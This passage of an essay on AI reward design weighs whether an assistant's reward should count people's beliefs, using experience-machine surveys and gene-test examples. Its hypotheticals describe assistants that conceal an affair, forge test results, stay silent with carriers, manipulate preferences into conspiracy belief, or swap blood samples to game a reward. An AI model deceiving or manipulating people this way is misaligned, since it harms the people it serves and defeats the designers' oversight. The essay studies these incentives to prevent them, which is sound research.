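| Already in the machine, with a prison outside | 87% |
| Already in the machine, with wealth in Monaco outside | 50% |
| Boris, much happier in the machine | 54.5% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 10% |
| An offer in 2062 | 42% |
| The same offer after family and friends have plugged in | 68% |

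These answers vary too much to support an argument that relies on nearly everybody refusing. But both surveys about Boris fit a reward that counts both reality and happiness. Suppose a life scores points for its happiness, plus 3 if it is lived in reality. If Boris's happiness would be 9 in the machine and 5 outside, the machine scores 9 and reality scores 8. If his happiness would be 7 either way, the machine scores 7 and reality scores 10. Rowland calls this view pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, and also uses it to explain why fewer of de Brigard's students stayed in the machine when the life outside was pleasant.

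If the two groups advising Boris were alike, at least 44 percent of people would switch from reality to the machine when it offers much more happiness. People who valued only contact with reality would not switch. But happiness can't be all that people value either, unless the nine in ten who chose reality when happiness was equal were just breaking a tie.

Of the options in these surveys, the pill comes closest to a partial machine. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it changes how people feel without changing how they perceive the world. That may be why more people accept it, though a pill is also more familiar than a tank. If the first explanation is right, it supports treating dread with medicine or company rather than false news. *Reality Doesn't Matter*, a 2025 chapter by De Brigard, offers another partial case, the meaning people find in virtual worlds such as Second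 Life. But users know that Second Life is virtual, so this doesn't show that false beliefs are good for them.

### Explaining the refusal away

De Brigard attributes the refusals to status quo bias, people's tendency to prefer whatever they already have. This bias would make people outside the machine stay out and people inside it stay in, regardless of how much they value reality. A value learner would have to decide whether to attribute the behaviour to a reward or to a bias, a choice that Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

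Weijers's results roughly indicate how large the bias is. Removing distracting details from Nozick's version raised acceptance by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger raised it by another 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added 12 more. So status quo bias probably explains some refusals. But Rowland points out that de Brigard's reversal doesn't remove the bias, because it makes the machine the status quo. Hawkins adds that the machine in de Brigard's scenarios had given people an ordinary life with good and bad parts. Their reluctance to leave it suggests that a simulated life isn't terrible, but doesn't show that it's the best life possible.

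People also have trouble imagining the machine as described. Weijers judged that 34 percent of those who refused Nozick's offer had ignored one of its conditions, for instance by worrying that the machine would break, and that 10 percent had added frightening details. Guido Löhr found such failures among 46 percent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 percent of the other people who did. But even if we exclude both groups of Weijers's refusals and keep every acceptance, about three in four of the remaining people still refused, so these failures explain less of the original result than its critics suggest.

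Hawkins raises a harder problem: people can want things for reasons unconnected with their own good. Hawkins would refuse the machine because anyone inside it never learns what happens to their loved ones, and would want to know this even if knowing did Hawkins no good. To count only self-interested refusals, a researcher would need to know which desires are self-interested, which already requires a theory of well-being.

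In the 2062 surveys, acceptance rose by 26 points when family and friends had already gone into machines. Weijers takes this to mean that reality is worth much less to people without their existing relationships. That is a reason to doubt that people care about reality in the abstract, but it doesn't support g(b) as a model of what they value. The machine offered everyone the experience of being with improved versions of the people they loved, so a person who cared only about that experience would have had no reason to wait until the real ones had gone into machines.

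Another debunking argument, from Matthew Silverstein, traces the intuition against the machine to the desire for pleasure, which he argued shapes all our other desires, including the desire for reality. On his account, people care about truth because it has usually served their happiness, and they go on caring about it in an imaginary case where it doesn't. Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us*, adds that telling people to ignore their practical reasons for avoiding the machine may not stop those reasons from affecting their reactions. People might dislike the machine less if the scenario included enough concrete detail to make those reasons irrelevant.

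Lin (2015) replies in *How to Use the Experience Machine* that even if Silverstein is right about how desires form, it doesn't follow that pleasure is the only good. Evolution may have shaped people's values because those values helped them reproduce, but nobody concludes that reproduction is the only thing worth valuing. This is a good reply to the claim that the origin of a desire supports hedonism, but it is less effective against Rawlette's more modest point that a reaction to a strange case may be a poor guide.

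### Comparing two lives

Lin thinks the argument works best when nobody has to choose whether to plug in. Hawkins gives an example based on one by the philosopher Roger Crisp. Molly lives happily to 100 in the real world. Scientists take her twin Polly away at birth and connect her to a machine that gives her exactly the same experiences as Molly for 100 years. Hedonism implies that their lives were equally good, so it is false if Molly's was better.

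Polly never chose anything, so status quo bias has little influence on the comparison. Both lives are over, so worries that the machine might break don't apply. Lin concludes that cases like this give some reason to reject hedonism but do not refute it.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer object that people may prefer Molly's life for moral reasons, because she did some good in the world and Polly did none. But someone whose spouse is secretly unfaithful can do as much for other people as someone whose spouse is faithful, and the deceived person's life still seems worse for them.

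Weijers and Nicholls object that choosing reality in these comparisons requires no sacrifice. Suppose someone is 99 percent sure that only experience matters, but thinks that if they are wrong, a real life is better by 8 points. Choosing the real life then gains them 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 points on average and loses them nothing, so they should choose it even though they are almost certain that hedonism is true. This weakens Rowland's result, because the survey asked what Boris should choose and had no option for saying that the lives were equal. But Rowland also asked people to explain their answers. Only one of the 73 people who chose reality said that it made no difference, and most said that reality matters in itself, which someone choosing it only in case hedonism is wrong would not say.

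The objection also applies less when people judge which life was better than when they choose between the two. The near-certain hedonist should take the real life but still say that the two are probably equal. Weijers and Nicholls propose a test that avoids the problem, in which people rate a very happy machine life and a slightly happy real one from 1 to 10. They suggest that hedonism faces a serious problem unless the vast majority rate the machine life higher. In the earlier survey about Boris, which comes close to this test, 45 percent chose the less happy life in reality. By Weijers and Nicholls's standard, this result counts against hedonism, although Weijers had concluded in 2014 that the scenario provided no strong evidence either way.

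### The deceived spouse and the patient who declines a test

The same method can test whether beliefs matter at all. Suppose two people do not carry the gene, never take the test, and have the same jobs, friends and health until they die at 80. One hardly thinks about the disease, while the other dreads it for twenty years without acting any differently. Under u(s), both lives have the same value, even though the second was surely worse for the person who lived it.

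Choosing calm requires no sacrifice in this comparison, just as choosing reality required none in Molly's case, so a convinced defender of u(s) could call the preference a hedge. Other evidence is harder to dismiss this way. Some participants in Ganguly and Tasoff's herpes experiment gave up $10 to avoid learning a test result, and a small majority of those advising Boris favored a happier life over reality. Refusing the machine therefore counts against rewarding only beliefs, but it is not a reason to exclude beliefs from the reward function.

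Nozick's experience machine does not show that an assistant should always tell people the truth. Suppose a faithful spouse is worth 10 to someone and trusting their spouse is worth 4. If the spouse is secretly having an affair, the person thinks they have a life worth 14, but their life is actually worth 4, and it will be worth 0 if they find out. Nozick's example shows that the deceived life is worse than the life they think they have, and anyone who values fidelity would already agree. But an assistant that cannot make the spouse faithful can only choose between the deceived life and the life after the person finds out. If its reward R(s, b) adds the two values, it will conceal the affair.

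On Parfit's success theory, the calculation may have left out a strong preference not to be deceived. If violating that preference subtracts 6, the deceived life is worth 4 − 6 = −2 and the truth is better. Parfit also describes objective list theories, on which some things are good or bad for people whatever they want. On such a theory, deception can be bad for someone who doesn't mind it. Nozick similarly thinks contact with reality matters whether or not people desire it. A learner can discover a preference against deception, but it could not learn from behaviour alone that deception harms people who have no such preference.

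A patient who declines the gene test, by contrast, has not been deceived, and if they put their chance of carrying the gene at 50 percent, their belief fits the evidence. They know they are missing a fact and have decided they would rather live without it. Preference-hedonism and the success theory can both count this choice as good for them, because the preference concerns their own life and state of mind. A theory on which knowledge is the only good would favour telling them anyway, but few people want to know everything. Even Nozick says only that people want their beliefs, "or certain of them," to be true.

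The patient's hope can also be about something true. A carrier who takes comfort in the thought "I may not have the gene" is right that the evidence leaves this open, so Feldman's adjustment need not reduce the value of that comfort. If an assistant forged a negative result, the carrier would instead take comfort in the false thought "I do not have the gene." They would feel better than before, but their comfort would now depend on a false belief, as the deceived spouse's enjoyment does.

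## The case for counting beliefs only when they are true or honestly formed

People who hold the middle position want an assistant to care about a person's hope and dread but to gain nothing by forging a letter, so they keep beliefs in the reward but restrict which ones count. Under an accuracy rule, comfort counts only to the extent that the belief behind it is true. Under a reference rule, the reward depends on the belief the person would have held if someone following a fixed policy had informed them. With an advance choice, the person decides beforehand how the assistant will inform them.

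The person in the examples below carries the gene but thinks there is an even chance of not having it. If b is the probability the person assigns to carrying the gene, the harm from the disease is 100 and dread is 10b². Comfort is 10 − 10b², so it is 10 for someone certain they don't carry the gene and 0 for someone certain they do.

### Paying for comfort only when it is true

A simple accuracy rule multiplies comfort by the probability the person gives to whatever is really the case:

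reward = u(s) + comfort × probability the person assigns to the truth

When the carrier thinks the odds are even, their comfort is 7.5 and half of it counts, or 3.75. If the assistant forges a negative result, comfort rises to 10, but none of it counts because the carrier now gives the truth zero probability. Forging therefore lowers the assistant's reward by 3.75. Feldman's truth-adjusted pleasure works in much the same way.

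Smaller distortions can still increase the comfort that counts. Suppose a carrier correctly puts their chance at 90 percent. Their comfort is 1.9, of which about 1.7 counts. A misleading hint that lowers b to 58 percent raises the counted comfort to about 3.8, because comfort grows faster than accuracy falls.

The accuracy rule also undervalues reasonable hope. Without a test, this person's comfort is 7.5. With one, it is either 10 or 0, which averages 5, so they would rather not know. Under the rule, staying untested is worth 3.75 and the test is still worth 5, so the assistant recommends the test to someone who has good reason to refuse it. A designer could instead compare the belief with the person's evidence. A belief in even odds would then count in full, and the assistant would respect the refusal, but it could still choose which evidence the person sees.

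An assistant that already knows the result has a similar choice under the original rule. It gains by telling non-carriers their result and loses by telling carriers theirs, so it stays silent with carriers, without having to say anything false. *Machine Bullshit* gives the example of a language model saying that a fund "has demonstrated strong returns" while leaving out the high risks. Checking the listener's beliefs instead of the speaker's sentences would catch this omission if the designer had thought to check beliefs about risk.

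Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, tested a measure of this kind. In one of their four tasks, a language model tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house, and might call a small house spacious. Their measure, belief misalignment, adds up the distance between the buyer's beliefs and the facts over a list of features. It matched human judgements of deception better than the four other measures they tried. Models trained to reduce deception with this kind of signal showed 77.6 percent less of it than other instruction-tuned models. This is good evidence that designers can train against false beliefs. However, the buyers were also language models, and the researchers had a complete list of the relevant facts about the house, which nobody has for a person's life.

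### Making the world fit the belief

An assistant can also make a pleasing belief accurate by changing the world. Repairing the gene does this, and everyone would welcome it. But suppose a manager wrongly believes that their team could not cope without them, and is proud of it. An assistant rewarded only for the manager's pride would gain nothing by interfering, because the manager already holds the belief. Under the accuracy rule, the assistant would gain by keeping the team badly informed until it could not cope alone.

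Forecasters face a related temptation to make their forecasts come true. A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts most, on average, when the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. One such rule penalises the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose a student has a 60 percent chance of passing an exam. An adviser who says so receives an average penalty of 0.24. If the adviser instead says "you will fail" and the student gives up, the forecast comes true and the penalty is 0.

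*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) shows that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world in this way, and proposes a class of rules that avoids this in a model where someone can audit the expert. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, found that the best-scoring forecast is often inaccurate once people have reacted to it. When there are two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, they can design rules that make the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as they like, but they prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. A personal assistant's forecasts will usually affect what they predict, but according to *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), most research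 on scoring rules still assumes that forecasts don't.

A limit on error avoids some of these problems because it does not reward the assistant for making beliefs more accurate. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that an assistant should maximise its estimate of a person's well-being only by means that do not, on average, increase errors in the beliefs that shape their preferences. For a carrier at even odds, a forged result breaks this limit but leaving the person untested does not, so the assistant has no reason to press them to take the test.

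Because the limit applies only on average, it still allows some overstatements. Suppose someone's real risk is 10 percent but they fear it is 50 percent, and the assistant has not seen their result. Their average squared error is 0.25. If the assistant says "you are clear" and they believe it, the average error falls to 0.1, so the limit allows the overstatement. Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch and report no experiments.

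### Scoring the belief an honest source would have produced

The reference rule ignores what the person actually believes:

reward = u(s) − 10 × (reference belief)²

The reference belief is the probability the person would give to carrying the gene if a fixed information policy had informed them about the world as it now is. Suppose the policy is to test everybody and report the truth, as an honest clinic would. The table shows how each act changes the reward when the person has an even chance of being a carrier.

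| What the assistant does | Belief counted in full, R(s, b) | Accuracy rule | Reference rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forges a negative result | +2.5 | −3.75 | 0 |
| Reports the true positive result | −7.5 | −3.75 | 0 |
| Repairs the gene and tells nobody | +100 | +100 | +110 |
| Repairs the gene and proves it | +102.5 | +106.25 | +110 |

Under the reference rule, the assistant is rewarded for making good news true but not for shaping the person's belief. Its reward also doesn't depend on whether the person takes the test. If the result had even a small use, such as completing a medical record, the assistant would announce the result, as it would under u(s).

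With this clinic as the reference, the rule is a state-based reward, because a carrier loses 110 and anyone else loses nothing, whatever they believe. Suppose instead that the person would learn only whether they have the early sign, which appears in 80 percent of carriers and 40 percent of other people. Repairing the gene then makes the sign less likely and earns about 1.5 for the belief, instead of 10. If the reference is to tell the person nothing, the repair earns only the 100 for health. The amount a cure earns for the person's belief therefore depends on which reference the designer chooses.

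### Removing the incentive to use a person's mind

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed the closest published relative of the reference rule. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to harm by deliberate action, and they give political beliefs as an example. Their agent scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under a default action:

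score of an action = reward it would bring if the delicate part followed its default course

Farquhar and colleagues draw the agent's situation as a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. An agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. They remove the chains that lead from the agent's actions to the delicate part, including those that pass through the rest of the world, and prove that the agent then has no incentive to control that part.

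If the person's belief is delicate and the default is to say nothing, a forged result earns nothing. Repairing the gene earns 100 for health, but nothing for the relief that honest news of the repair would bring. The reference rule blocks only the effect of the assistant's words on the belief, and keeps the effect of the gene.

In Farquhar and colleagues' first test, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can get past by pushing them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. The agent with the new objective treats the person's position as delicate and takes the long way. When the researchers made a tenth of its actions random, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then took the short way. An assistant built like this might not try to mislead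 anyone, but if it misled someone by mistake, it could then exploit the false belief.

The second test simulated a system that recommends articles to users, who grow more interested in whatever topics they see. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed the change in those preferences without noticeably reducing the accuracy of the recommendations. But preferences drifted even when the recommendations were random. A system with no incentive to change people can still change them, so the method is safe only if accidental effects are mostly harmless. Farquhar and colleagues call this property stability and say that proving it is an open problem. Stability fails, for example, if the articles that interest someone most also radicalise them.

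Another approach is to stop the agent from planning far enough ahead to benefit from its influence. *MONA* (2025) describes agents that act for immediate reward and for an overseer's approval of each step. It proves that such agents have no incentive to control later states or rewards, though they still have an incentive to control the immediate state and the approval. This would discourage an assistant from spending months making a person easier to please, but it would not stop the assistant from telling a single reassuring lie that the overseer also believed.

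### Choosing what to compare with

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the broader problem of an AI that can change how a person judges its actions. They model the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions as a "cognitive state" that the AI can influence. In one of their examples, Bob would rate being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but after seeing some, he would rate being shown more at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, and plans at least three steps ahead, turns him into a conspiracy theorist. They prove more generally that, in simple cases with two cognitive states, an AI that plans far enough ahead will influence the person if doing so leads to higher long-run ratings than it could otherwise achieve.

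They compare eight objectives, several of which use what would have happened without the AI as a reference:

- **Natural shifts:** The AI judges results by the preferences the person would have developed without it. This avoids freezing people as they are, but the AI may still push them towards something they will hate. Derek wants above all to be a poet, and the AI encourages him, although he will be miserable once he is one.
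- **No influence:** The AI pursues the person's current satisfaction, but only in ways that leave their preferences to develop as they would have without it. In most of the examples, the only way to obey is to do nothing.
- **Unambiguous improvement:** The AI acts only if every version of the person it could bring about would consider the result at least as good as inaction. Doing nothing always qualifies, and often nothing else does.

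Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either encourage influence people may not want or make the AI too cautious. Their examples are small and invented, so they show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. These objectives also don't replace the reference rule. Judging by natural preferences changes who evaluates the forged result, but someone may have wanted to be calm long before the AI arrived, so the forgery could still score well. For beliefs, Carroll and colleagues suggest judging events as the person would if their beliefs were correct, so that the AI cannot gain by making those beliefs worse.

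Kanwal and Tran also show that changing the story behind an example can make the same influence look welcome or sinister, even when the mathematics stays the same. A designer therefore cannot work out from the equations what to compare the AI's influence with. For someone whose family never discusses illness, the comparison might be with the family's silence, a frank doctor or a leaflet. They say that minimal intervention may be a sensible baseline in some settings, but that an educational system might be better compared with a human tutor. They add that no intervention is a poor baseline when the person's present course already involves addiction or discrimination, because the AI would then help to preserve the harm.

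### Letting the person choose how to be told

If designers cannot settle on a reference, they can ask the person. Before the test, the person picks an information policy, which may be to hear nothing. The assistant then looks for the plan with the highest u(s) among those that follow the policy. Nobody has to estimate the person's dread, because the person takes it into account when choosing the policy.

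The person has to understand what each policy would do. "Tell me only if it's good news" would not lower average dread, even though it sounds kinder than hearing everything, because silence would then mean that the person is a carrier. An assistant that accepted this instruction without explaining this would not have meaningful consent.

The assistant also has to ask before it knows the result. If it asked only carriers whether they wanted to hear something about their genes, the question would reveal the result. Its reward should not depend on which policy the person picks, or it will steer them towards whichever one is easiest to satisfy.

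A promise to follow the policy is useful only if the person can rely on it. Heitzig and Potham propose an AI that tries to increase people's power to reach their goals, and this aim gives it a reason to make such promises. In their model, people plan for the worst thing the AI has not ruled out. If the AI might forge test results, a patient cannot safely act on an all-clear letter. By committing never to forge one, the AI makes the letter useful and increases the patient's power.

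### Changes of mind and emergencies

People may regret the instructions they gave. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who tells an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to help her order some. An assistant that always obeys the first instruction can lock people into preferences they have outgrown, while one that always obeys the latest has an incentive to change their minds. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that an AI should follow legitimate changes in moral preferences, such as those that come from thinking over the information, and may ignore illegitimate ones. The AI therefore has to know what caused a change. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) similarly distinguishes a preference induced by an AI from an informed commitment that the person endorses and can revise.

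Medical news is simpler than Alice's diet in one respect, because learning it can't be undone, while someone who has chosen not to know can still find out later. It therefore makes sense for an assistant to obey "stop telling me" at once and to wait a few days before acting on "tell me now". It should also ask again when circumstances change. A person who refused the test because nothing could be done might want it if regulators approved a treatment. To avoid revealing anything, the assistant would have to ask everyone who had refused, whatever their result.

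Emergencies are harder to plan for. Suppose the laboratory finds a treatable heart condition in the same blood sample. The person asked not to hear about one incurable disease, and probably did not mean to refuse news that could save their life. The assistant could tell them whenever the news would improve u(s) by more than a threshold they set in advance. It should not consider their comfort in that decision, because doing so could give it a reason to withhold the heart diagnosis.

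Exceptions also change what the person can infer from the assistant's silence. If the assistant will tell the person when it notices the early sign of the inherited disease, hearing nothing lowers b from 1/2 to 1/4, and hearing something raises it to 2/3. Average dread rises from 2.5 to about 2.9, which may be acceptable if the sign affects whether the person can drive safely.

A relative's test result can make it impossible to fully honour a person's choice not to know their own. If an adult daughter tests positive, and the disease runs only on her father's side, her father must be a carrier too. The assistant can respect his wish not to know when it talks to him, but that wish is not a good reason to keep her own result from her.

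### Objections from both sides

Those who favour a state-based reward expect an assistant to exploit any belief term through errors in its model of the person. Under the reference rule, it could swap blood samples at the clinic. The honest clinic would then report a negative result, the reference belief would fall to 0, and the assistant would gain 10 without changing the gene. A designer who anticipates this can block it by fixing the clinic's accuracy as well as its honesty.

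Errors do damage even without sabotage. Suppose an assistant estimates the value of 1,000 equally good plans, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. If it picks the plan with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 3.2 too high on average. Estimates of health have the same problem, but doctors can later check whether a patient is healthy, whereas nobody can observe what that patient would have believed under a policy that was never used.

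Researchers can make this comparison with an AI. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) adjusts a language model's reports by comparing them with what the same model would report if nothing were pressing it to agree with the user. The aim is for the model to resist pressure but still respond to evidence, and the method worked across three families of models. A person cannot be reset and asked again, so the nearest substitute is to compare groups. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this by measuring how far talking to a model changes people's beliefs compared with reading a static card. This can estimate the average effect of a conversation, but not what a particular patient would otherwise have believed. That is a strong objection to relying on the reference rule for individuals. It is a weaker objection to an advance choice, because an auditor can check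 whether the assistant followed the policy without knowing what anyone believed.

Defenders of belief-based welfare object that the conditions discard comfort people really feel. Suppose a dying man is wrongly sure that his estranged son has forgiven him. The accuracy rule gives his peace of mind no value, although he will never learn the truth. The reference rule can disregard even well-founded comfort. Someone who faces a 10 percent risk but fears it is 90 percent feels dread of 8.1. An honest explanation would reduce this to 0.1, but the assistant would receive no reward for it because the reference belief stays the same.

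A designer could partly answer this objection by counting the greater of the person's actual dread and the dread they would feel under the reference policy. The honest explanation would then earn 8, and a forged result would lower the person's dread by a further 0.1 but add nothing to the reward. The assistant would also have to estimate actual dread, which it could get wrong. In the dying man's case, much depends on the reference policy. If nobody mentions the son under that policy, the assistant gains nothing by inventing the forgiveness, but it has a reason not to take that belief away from him.
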